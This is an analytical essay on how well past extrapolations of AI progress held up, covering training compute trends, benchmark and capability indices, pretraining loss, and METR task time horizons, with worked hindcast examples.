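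A training run of the forecast 8.5 × 10²⁸ operations would also have needed about 80 million of Nvidia's A100 chips, the type OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4, running for 100 days at 40% utilisation. The chips would have drawn more than 60 gigawatts, nearly twice the highest demand New York State has ever recorded. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world's AI chips were together equivalent to around 20 million H100s by May 2026. An H100 is about three times as fast as an A100, so even that stock would have been too small for the run that the 2018 trend line predicted for March 2023.

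OpenAI did consider limits in 2018. It thought the largest runs used hardware costing single-digit millions of dollars and noted that the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, "so absolute limits remain far away". That limit was far above what the largest runs cost, but the trend would have reached it in about five years, because going from $5 million to $1 trillion takes less than 18 doublings at 3.4 months each. If chips kept getting cheaper, it would have taken about six years. OpenAI's more cautious prediction was that the trend could continue for "several more years", but by its own measure the trend was already over.

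In *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Musser (2022) set out the full argument that practical limits would slow the growth of training compute. They extrapolated the 3.4-month doubling, calculated its cost, and concluded that growth at that rate "cannot be sustained for long" and that a slowdown might have begun. They cited training costs, the supply of AI chips and the engineering difficulty of running so many processors together.

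Growth in training compute slowed, as predicted, but compute did not level off. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 1,600 times as many as GPT-3. If compute had doubled every six months from GPT-4 onward, it would have reached 5.3 × 10²⁶ operations by that date. The estimates are too imprecise to confirm so close a match, but they show that the trend had not stopped.

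The cost limit moved because investors became willing to pay far more. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI analysis, Josh You reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That money also pays for research and for serving customers, so it doesn't measure any single training run. But the increase does show that a budget from 2022 was a poor guide to a budget four years later. A cost limit is useful for ruling out growth that would soon exceed national output, but much less useful for predicting how much companies will spend below that level.

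Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* extends the six-month doubling but assumes that it will give way to Moore's law after 8 to 18 years. That end date isn't derived from the curve, and if the period is counted from 2022, it can't be scored before 2030.

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which Epoch AI published in August 2024, estimates how large a training run could be in 2030 given limits on power, chip production, training data and the time that chips need to exchange results. It finds that power and chip production are the tightest constraints. It concludes that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, around 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4, would probably be feasible. It expects that a single site could supply 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030 and that a run spread over several sites could use more.

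So far the chip estimate looks reasonable. The world's stock of chips in May 2026 could complete such a run in about 290 days if it did nothing else, and manufacturers have until 2030 to add to it. Training compute would have to double every seven and a half months from Grok 4's level to reach 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030, which is slower than it has been doubling. The power estimate can't be scored yet because it describes 2030. The calculation is about what companies could do, so if they find cheaper ways to improve their models and never do a run of that size, this would not show that the limits were miscalculated.

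Epoch AI's 2026 article describes another limit, which depends less on guesses about spending. Anthropic and OpenAI use a minority of the world's AI compute, so for the next few years their compute can grow faster than the world total as they take a larger share. That share can't exceed 100%, and Epoch AI thinks continued scaling after that would need an economic transformation. Moore made a similar argument when he compared the chip industry's revenue with world output.

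### When the held-out values are estimates

OpenAI never published GPT-4's training compute, so the hindcast uses Epoch AI's estimate as the "true" value. Most recent values in any compute dataset are also estimates. Sevilla and colleagues warned in 2022 that little information was available on closed commercial systems, which now include nearly all of the largest models.

To allow for errors, each estimate of training compute was multiplied by a random number between a half and two, and the trend was refitted. This was repeated 1,000 times. The method accounts for independent errors, which mostly cancel out across 100 models. It leaves out errors that affect many models in the same direction, such as overestimating how efficiently a company uses its chips.

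In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and that public estimates for Claude had typically been too high (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The post also contains the company's pretraining loss curve. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of the models below that level set new performance records, and that Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress. Anthropic had made an earlier correction in March 2025, when it told Ethan Mollick, a professor who had written about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that the model did not belong in the 10²⁶ class (Willison 2025).

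Such a figure depends on many guesses. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, outside estimator Vladimir Nesov writes that he had put the initial training of the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10²⁶ operations. He had chosen assumptions that fit Anthropic's prices and probable profit. To fit the new information, he changes his assumptions about the models' size, how efficiently the chips run, how much text the models read per parameter, and whether the training used 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Chips usually do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, so the operation count for the same chips and running time can depend on which format was used.

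Revising compute estimates can change the apparent trend. Suppose the compute used in each year's largest training run appears to have quadrupled annually, but the estimates for the last two years turn out to be four times too high. In the corrected series, compute doesn't grow in the first of those two years and quadruples in the second.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
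| Original estimates | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| Revised estimates | 1 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 |
| Forecast A from 2024: growth stays fourfold | | | | 64 | 256 |
| Forecast B from 2024: growth falls to twofold | | | | 32 | 64 |

The original estimates give a doubling time of six months, and the revised ones give 8.6 months. If only the 2026 value had changed, the doubling time would be 7.5 months. If all five original estimates had been four times too high, it would still be six months, because an error shared by every model doesn't change the slope of the trend. Recent estimates are the most likely to be wrong, because companies have become more secretive, and they also have the most influence on the slope, because they are at the end of the record.

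The effect on the hindcast is worse. With the original values, forecast A is exactly right, while B is half the true value in 2025 and a quarter of it in 2026. With the revised values, A is four times the true value in both years, while B is double the true value in 2025 and exactly right in 2026. The sum of squared errors in natural logarithms rises from 0 to 3.8 for A and falls from 2.4 to 0.5 for B. The revision alone changes which forecast scores better, and readers could easily mistake the 2025 plateau in the revised series for the start of a ceiling.

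Errors of that size would not make the 2018 trend accurate. If GPT-4 used four times as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, the 3.4-month forecast would still be 1,000 times too high, instead of 4,000. But they could change which of the slower rates fits better. On Epoch AI's estimate, the 9.9-month doubling time gives a much closer forecast than the six-month one. With four times as much compute for GPT-4, the six-month forecast would be closer, at about three times too high, while the 9.9-month forecast would be about six times too low.

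Kaplan's statement may change a trend fitted to notable models more than one fitted to the largest models. It covers "most" of the year's Claude models, and Nesov points out that this leaves room for the biggest, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10²⁶ operations. He guesses that the first version of Fable used 3 × 10²⁶. If training compute had doubled every six months since GPT-4, it would have reached 3.8 × 10²⁷ by December 2026, more than ten times his guess. If he is right and no other developer has trained something much larger, compute growth has slowed since Grok 4. By Kaplan's account, models that used less compute than outsiders assumed were still advancing the frontier during the year.

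## Benchmark scores, capability indices and pretraining loss

Training compute is an input to a model, whereas benchmarks measure the model's performance. Most benchmarks report the percentage of correct answers, which cannot rise above 100% even if the underlying ability keeps improving.

### Ceilings that belong to the test

Suppose a developer's models improve at a perfectly steady rate, so that their capability, *C*, rises by one unit a year. Each test has a difficulty, *D*, and a model's score on it is

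score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*C* − *D*))).

Suppose also that a task's difficulty is the natural logarithm of the minutes a human expert needs for it. The 50% time horizon is then exp(*C*) minutes.

| Year | Capability | Easy test (difficulty 2) | Hard test (difficulty 6) | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12% | 0.2% | 1 minute |
| 1 | 1 | 27% | 0.7% | 3 minutes |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 2% | 7 minutes |
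| 3 | 3 | 73% | 5% | 20 minutes |
| 4 | 4 | 88% | 12% | 55 minutes |
| 5 | 5 | 95% | 27% | 2.5 hours |
| 6 | 6 | 98% | 50% | 6.7 hours |

An analyst with only the easy test would see an S-curve that a logistic fits perfectly, and the logistic would beat an exponential in any hindcast that reached year three or later. But the curve's ceiling comes from how the test is scored, and its inflection point, in year two, is just the date when the models' capability matched the test's difficulty. An analyst with only the hard test would see scores more than double every year up to year five and might report explosive growth. Neither pattern shows whether ability has a limit, and in this example it has none.

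Scores can also level off below 100%, for instance because some of the official answers are wrong. That ceiling belongs to the test too.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

Psychologists who design exams developed item response theory to compare candidates who have sat different papers, and ECI applies it to AI models. The formula is the one above with one more parameter:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

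The slope *a*, called discrimination, determines how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A fitting procedure jointly estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty and slope of every benchmark, which requires some models to have scores on more than one test. In year five of the table, a model scores 95% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one, so the tests are four units apart in difficulty if both slopes are 1. Once models score near 100% on the easy test, the hard one can still distinguish between them, so estimated capability can keep rising after any single benchmark has stopped being useful.

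The weakness is that the distance between two models depends on the formula. A rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 88% to 95% both count as one unit, but no data show that these are equal gains in ability. Other S-shaped formulas might fit the same scores about as well and would space the models differently, so a trend that is straight on one index could curve slightly on another.

The same objection applies to the best-known contrast in AI forecasting, between ECI, which has risen in roughly straight lines, and time horizons, which have risen exponentially. METR's formula for a time horizon is the item response formula, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of *C* and the logarithm of the task's length in place of *D*. The two charts may therefore show the same trend on different scales, like the second and last columns of the table. People who say that AI is improving steadily could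 agree about every model with people who say that it is improving exponentially.

The logarithm of human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's method to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to this logarithm. They found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rises close to linearly with the logarithm elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A system that improved at a constant rate would move quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range and then seem to slow down.

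In a retrodiction, analysts can say whether progress was exponential or logistic only after they have chosen a scale. But if new models stopped beating old ones on tests where they still had plenty of room to improve, progress would have stalled on every scale that keeps the models in the same order. A score stuck near 100% doesn't show such a stall. Analysts can also avoid the problem of choosing a scale by converting their forecasts back into something directly observable, such as the percentage of tasks that a model will complete.

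### Early tests of scaling predictions

Long before anyone fitted curves to ECI, researchers were extrapolating scaling laws, which relate a model's error to the amount of data or compute used to train it. Error has a floor instead of a ceiling. The usual formula is

error = *E* + *b* × *n*^(−*c*),

where *n* is the number of training examples, *E* is the floor and *c* determines how fast the remaining error shrinks.

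Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, argued that researchers should judge scaling laws by how well they extrapolate, whereas most simply reported the best-fitting parameters. To illustrate, they fitted a scaling law for an image classifier to results from up to 500 million training examples and checked it against results from one to two billion. Curves with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 fitted the first set almost equally well, because a higher floor could make up for a faster decline. The best fit had an exponent of 0.24, but an exponent of 0.40 best predicted the held-out results.

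Halving the distance to the floor takes 18 times as much data with an exponent of 0.24, but less than six times as much with an exponent of 0.40. Within the fitted range, a change in the exponent can be offset by a change in the floor, but outside it the two no longer compensate for each other. The same is true of market size and imitation in the Bass model.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also proposed a more flexible formula that allows for an early stage in which a model does little better than guessing. They compared it with three older formulas on about 90 tasks, fitting each to the first half of the range of training set sizes and scoring it on the second half. Their formula extrapolated more accurately across a wide range of models and subjects. The test was mild, though, because the largest training set was only twice the size of the largest one used for fitting.

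Longer extrapolations are riskier. *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024) used scaling laws to compare two proposed changes to training. One proposal's results diverged from its scaling law's prediction before compute had grown tenfold, and the other's diverged before compute had grown thirtyfold. Both laws captured the overall trend, but not precisely enough to predict which proposal would be better at full scale.

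Leaving out the floor can do more damage than noise. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that this can easily make the exponent look less than half its true size. Suppose the true error is 1 + *n*^(−0.3), so that no amount of data can bring it below 1. As *n* rises from 1 to 100, the error falls from 2 to 1.25, and a formula with no floor would put the exponent at 0.10 instead of 0.30. If *n* then rises another hundredfold, that formula predicts an error of 0.78, while the true error is 1.06.

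### Predicting benchmark scores

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but most people care more about which tasks it can do. In 2024, David Owen of Epoch AI studied how well training compute predicts benchmark scores. Developers often train small models on more text than would be efficient, because small models are cheaper to run. These models have used more compute than their ability suggests, so Owen replaced the actual amount with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss.

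Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, adopted this adjustment and ran a hindcast of six forecasting methods on 38 language models. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size and predicted each later group from all the groups before it (an expanding window). They scored only the predictions for frontier models, on six benchmarks.

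Each method predicts benchmark scores from training compute or release date. The direct methods fit an S-curve to the scores. The others first use a straight line to predict a general measure of ability, then use an S-curve to convert that measure into a score. The measure is either the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers, or PC-1, a weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. The table gives typical errors in percentage points.

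| Route to the score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date was a better starting point than compute for both two-step methods. This is surprising because it was the worst predictor of scores in a separate test on all 38 models. A likely reason is that companies release weak and strong models in the same month, so the date is a poor guide to how an average model performs. For frontier models, the date roughly reflects the combined effect of growing compute and better algorithms. Each group had few frontier models, and Pimpale and colleagues warn that the errors are noisy.

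Pimpale and colleagues then made real forecasts for January 2026. They used Elo, although PC-1 had done slightly better, because Elo ratings were available for nearly every public frontier model. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real problems in open-source software, they forecast that models would solve 54% of the problems with only simple tools and 87% with the best publicly known set-up. The gap reflects how much the tools matter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with their own simple tools and 62% with the best public ones.

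The best published scores in January 2026 were a little above 80%, so the higher forecast was about six points too high, which is less than the typical error in the hindcast. Pimpale and colleagues had worried that their forecasts would be too low, because their method ignored the gains from letting models work longer on each problem. The small error is less impressive because scores can't exceed 100%. With the true score at about 81%, even a forecast that greatly overestimated ability could have been at most 19 points too high.

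Pimpale and colleagues modelled ability as a straight line through time with no ceiling, and used an S-curve only to convert ability to score. They assumed a top score of 100% on SWE-bench and used an estimate of the highest achievable score for RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. The forecast that scores would flatten therefore did not test whether ability would flatten.

### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

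In April 2026, Epoch AI ran a hindcast of the ability trend to test whether progress had sped up. It used four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index that Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks with the item response formula, and a similar index based on WeirdML V2. In WeirdML V2, models write machine-learning code and have five attempts to submit a working program.

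Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, *t* is the number of years since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | Can it slow down? |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | *a* + *bt* | No |
| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Two straight lines | Yes |
| Line with at most one break | One line, or two with different slopes | Yes |
| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*), *c* at least 0 | No |
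| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*², *c* at least 0 | No |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, *p* above 1 | No |
| Exponential | *a* + *b* exp(*ct*), *c* above 0 | No |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | No |

Epoch used expanding training windows. The first ended in January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch scored each forecast at five distances, from the next release to everything in the following year, and chose six months in advance as the main one. It also ran a drop-one check, which removed a tenth of the days at a time in the daily versions of the data. Epoch counted any curve that beat the winner in at least 5% of the trials among the best performers.

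ECI, time horizons and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted these three measures best overall. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine the growth rate precisely. The single straight line predicted best on WeirdML.

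Epoch suggests that WeirdML differs because it gives models few attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated consist mainly of programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, so both suit reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from those that succeed. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

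The agreement between those three measures is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all three could share the same error. Harder tests of mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning became common at about the same time as reasoning models. If the newer tests separate strong models more sharply and the formula doesn't fully correct for this, steady progress will appear to speed up when models reach them.

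The main limitation of Epoch's comparison as a test for a ceiling is that none of its eight curves levels off. Five can only speed up, one can only stay straight, and the other two can show a slowdown only as a change to another straight line. These were reasonable choices for testing acceleration, but the result isn't evidence against a ceiling. A logistic curve in ECI points speeds up until its inflection point, so one with a distant ceiling could have matched the acceleration about as well as the exponential did.

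The winning model also benefited from hindsight. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024, three months after the first ECI window ends. Nobody fitting a curve in June 2024 would have known to fit a second line to reasoning models. The hindcast therefore supports the split as a description of what happened, and perhaps as a guide to the next six months, but forecasters could not have used it to predict the break. The record is also short, since only three separate six-month periods fit between June 2024 and April 2026.

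### When one laboratory moves the frontier

The frontier consists of whichever company is ahead at the time, though Epoch's curves treat it as a single process. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, broke frontier ECI down by company after METR published a study of Anthropic in November 2026. The 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI and carried it past its rivals, so for a while the frontier trend was nearly the same as OpenAI's. Anthropic's trend did not accelerate until late 2025, when its slope also roughly doubled.

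An invented example shows how this affects the combined trend. Company A's models gain 6 points per period for two periods and 12 per period after that. Company B's gain 7 per period for four periods and then 14.

| Period | Company A | Company B | Frontier | Frontier gain over two periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | |
| 2 | 112 | 114 | 114 | 14 |
| 4 | 136 | 128 | 136 | 22 |
| 6 | 160 | 156 | 160 | 24 |
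| 8 | 184 | 184 | 184 | 24 |
| 10 | 208 | 212 | 212 | 28 |

Each company's rate doubles once. A's doubling is obvious on the frontier, but B's doesn't show there until period 8, when B catches up and the frontier rises from 24 to 28. An analyst who looked only at B would see a dramatic break in period 4. If an analyst counted both doublings as speed-ups of the whole field, they would conclude that progress is now four times as fast as at the beginning, when it is twice as fast.

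METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data from Anthropic and interviewed roughly 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Readers can check only part of the argument because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

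nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's break is simply large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, arriving a year later than it did at OpenAI. OpenAI's doubling in 2024 had about the same size and shape, and nobody attributed it to coding agents, which were not very good then. This is a serious objection to the 80% figure, though similar curves can have different causes, and METR saw evidence that outsiders have not.

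The mix of models within one company can also create or exaggerate a break in the trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's capability scores with different groups of models, such as public models only or the Opus family only. The data fit quite well with a jump when Anthropic introduced the larger Mythos family, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. If so, much of the apparent acceleration was a one-time jump from moving to a larger kind of model.

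### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss avoids some of the problems with benchmarks, since no one has to write new tests as models approach the maximum score on old ones. In November 2026 Pachocki published the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI base models, which are models that have only been through pretraining. OpenAI measured all of them on the same text, taken from its own code and kept out of their training.

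GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a later model reached 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) a typical probability of 37%. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to 40%, and a loss of 0.76 to 47%.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's paper for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), fits two connected straight lines to the loss data, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from four to ten, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

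A hindcast from the earlier years would have missed almost all of the improvement:

1. The old slope predicts a fall of 0.022 × 0.75, or about 0.02, in the nine months from February to November 2026.
2. The new slope gives a fall of 0.156 × 0.75, or about 0.12.
3. The hindcast therefore puts the November loss about 0.10 too high.
4. At the old rate, a fall of 0.12 would have taken more than five years, until about the middle of 2031.

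This slightly simplifies a real hindcast, because Cotra and colleagues estimated both slopes from the whole record. A line fitted only to 2022–2025 might be a little steeper or flatter, but not by enough to make the forecast accurate.

The decline was uneven even in the slow period. The fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 0.08, which would have taken more than three and a half years at the old slope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Apart from GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, progress in pretraining had nearly stopped. At the end of 2025, an analyst fitting a curve with a floor would probably have put the floor not far below 0.9, but OpenAI's models fell below that level within months.

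The hindcast fails because growth sped up after a plateau, as training compute did between GPT-3 and GPT-4, whereas the usual danger in extending a trend is that growth will slow. The more an analyst trusted the plateau, the worse the forecast would have been. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the chart as confirmation that pretraining never hit a wall. That is true of the whole record, but it would have been hard to show from the data up to GPT-5.2.

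Some of the next tokens in any text are unpredictable, so the loss can't reach zero, but nobody knows where its floor is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this uncertainty among the difficulties that Pachocki acknowledged. If the floor is 0.6, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed almost half of the avoidable loss. If it is 0.3, the fall removed about a quarter. The straight-line trend could therefore be near its end or far from it.

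The measurements are also open to doubt. OpenAI's newer models divide text into tokens differently from GPT-4. If the newer method needs 10% fewer tokens for the same text, each token carries more information, and the loss of a model that predicts the text exactly as well as before would rise from 0.91 to 1.01. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this, in which case some of the flat period could conceal real progress. OpenAI has said that the set of held-out text is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

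### Explanations for the faster fall

One possible reason for the break is that AI had begun to speed up pretraining research. METR's study of Anthropic gives this some support, although it covers a different company and mostly different measures. But Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, which suggests that he does not see the 2026 improvement as that avalanche.

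gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a duller explanation. It was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, long enough for another large training run, since outsiders think these take three or four months. OpenAI could have solved its technical problems, applied two years of ordinary research and then used computing power that it had built up in the meantime. gw doesn't insist that this is what happened but calls it the hypothesis to beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

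The timing of the break fits gw's account well. The two explanations imply different forecasts, so later models can help decide between them. From GPT-3.5 to the model that reached 0.76, the loss fell by 0.23 in a little over four years, or roughly 0.05 a year. If OpenAI's researchers made steady progress and only the results arrived late, that long-run average is a better basis for forecasting than either of METR's slopes.

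| Assumption | Fall in loss over the next 12 months |
|---|---|
| OpenAI returns to its rate before February 2026 | 0.02 |
| The gains were late, and the long-run average continues | about 0.05 |
| The rate of 2026 continues | 0.16 |

A fall of 0.16 or more would count heavily against the delay explanation. A fall of 0.05 would be consistent with either that explanation or a burst of AI-assisted progress that had run out. OpenAI's chart plots the loss only against the date. Plotting it against training compute, as Raschka would like to see, would help separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods.

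After Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, METR added a comparison to its analysis. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than at OpenAI. METR thinks this may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. One would expect this difference if a backlog at OpenAI explains much of its break. But if the acceleration at Anthropic is real, a backlog at OpenAI can't explain it. The two companies used different text, so the levels of their curves aren't directly comparable.

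### Why ECI shows no break in 2026

Better pretraining should make models more capable, yet neither ECI nor the METR Capability Index shows a break when OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster. In a note of December 5, 2026, three METR researchers proposed that OpenAI's progress has come from a varying mixture of better pretraining and better use of extra output tokens, the text models write while working through a problem. Models differ in how well they use these tokens, and improvements in that skill can raise benchmark scores even if the base model hardly changes. The benchmarks behind both indices don't fix how much a model writes.

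The years before the break fit this account. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. That 22-point gap is slightly larger than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which ECI fixes at 20 points. Kaplan likewise reports that large-scale reinforcement learning produced big gains in ECI with almost no change in loss.

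ECI began rising faster in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat, and stayed on its trend in 2026, when the loss fell faster. If both measures are accurate and pretraining contributes much to ECI, gains from other sources must have shrunk just as pretraining improved. That is possible, since a company with a better base model might put less effort into reasoning for a while, but it requires a convenient coincidence. Alternatively, equal falls in loss may not produce equal rises in ECI, which would again be a problem of scale.

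METR presents the note as a hypothesis and says it has reviewed such notes less than its full reports. Researchers could test the hypothesis by giving every model the same small limit on output tokens and checking whether scores then follow the loss more closely. A forecaster who had used either measure to predict the other would have missed both breaks.

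## Task time horizons

A time horizon is easier to picture than an ECI score or a change in pretraining loss, because METR expresses it in hours of human work. Its growth is the best-known evidence that AI progress is exponential, and several analysts have challenged that conclusion by fitting other curves to the same data.

### How METR estimates a horizon

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The first version of the paper used 170 tasks from three collections.

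| Collection | Tasks | Human time per task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to about 30 hours | Write a script that converts data to another format |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Research engineering in machine learning |

The estimate takes four steps.

1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For 21 tasks without a usable time, METR's researchers estimated one.
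2. Each AI system attempts every task about eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve to the system's results, which gives its horizon.
4. METR plots the logarithm of each system's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line.

The curve in step three is

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, the paper gives *h* as 59 minutes in one place and around 50 in another. The model's 80% horizon was about 15 minutes, which implies a β of about 1. It would therefore complete a 15-minute task four times out of five, a one-hour task half the time and a four-hour task one time in five.

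The horizon doubled about every seven months (212 days, 95% interval 171 to 249) from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 80% horizons were about five times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 213 days.

### The seven-month trend and its backcast

METR also fitted linear and hyperbolic curves to these models' time horizons, but the exponential fitted much better. The table shows why with a rough calculation of the time horizon each curve implies for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Each curve passes through the two ends of the trend, about 2.6 seconds for GPT-2 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

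| Curve | Implied horizon for GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Linear | 40 minutes |
| Exponential | 6 minutes |
| Hyperbolic | 8 seconds |

Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4's horizon at 4 minutes, and only the exponential is close to that. Each doubling of the hyperbola takes half as long as the one before. If it rises a thousandfold in six years, nearly all of the growth comes at the end, and it would become infinite less than two days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release. That is strong evidence against this particular hyperbola, but not against curves whose doublings shorten more gradually.

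METR's fits were in-sample, but it also ran a backcast. Its early work measured nine models from 2023 and 2024, using only HCAST and RE-Bench. Horizons seemed to double about every six months, but the error bars were very wide, and the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of about three months. Kwa and colleagues decided that extrapolating from such a short record would be unreliable. They wrote the SWAA tasks to measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which could do almost nothing that takes a person more than a minute.

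The time horizon's estimated doubling time was 191 days for the recent models with Claude 3.7 Sonnet added and 212 days for the whole record, a difference of about 11%. This was a better test than most backcasts because METR first saw the recent trend before it measured the old models, and it wrote the SWAA tasks without looking at how AI systems performed on them.

The 11% difference understates how wrong the backcast could have been, because the longer record also includes the recent models. Counting back from GPT-4's 4 minutes, a 191-day doubling time puts GPT-2 at 1.1 seconds, and a 212-day doubling time puts it at 1.8 seconds. These estimates are still close after four years of extrapolation. The old and new models also faced different kinds of tasks. The SWAA tasks are single steps, many of them multiple choice, and success rates jump at the boundary between SWAA and HCAST.

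The faster trend would have failed this test badly. For the 2024 models, the paper gives a more exact doubling time of 104 days, which, extended backward, would give GPT-2 a time horizon of about a hundredth of a second. The backcast showed that the pace of 2024 was new, and METR kept seven months as its main estimate. METR had much less confidence in the recent trend, which rested on only six models even with those from early 2025 included.

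### A hindcast to Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, 346 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The next table projects Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon forward over that period at three growth rates, all of which a forecaster could have taken from METR's discussion in March 2025. The projections start from both of the paper's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon.

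| Doubling time | Forecast from 50 minutes | Forecast from 59 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 212 days | 2.6 hours | 3.0 hours |
| Four months | 6.0 hours | 7.0 hours |
| 104 days | 8.4 hours | 9.9 hours |

METR estimated the time horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The forecast from the seven-month trend was too low by a factor of four to five and falls outside the interval. Both faster forecasts fall inside it, so the measurement can't show which of them was more accurate.

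The growth rate that would have failed the backcast gave the best forecast. The backcast correctly showed that growth had sped up only recently, but it couldn't show how long the new pace would last. OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time for training compute was also too fast to extend into the past, and that trend was already ending when OpenAI published it. Backcasts from the two trends would have looked equally bad, but only the time-horizon trend continued.

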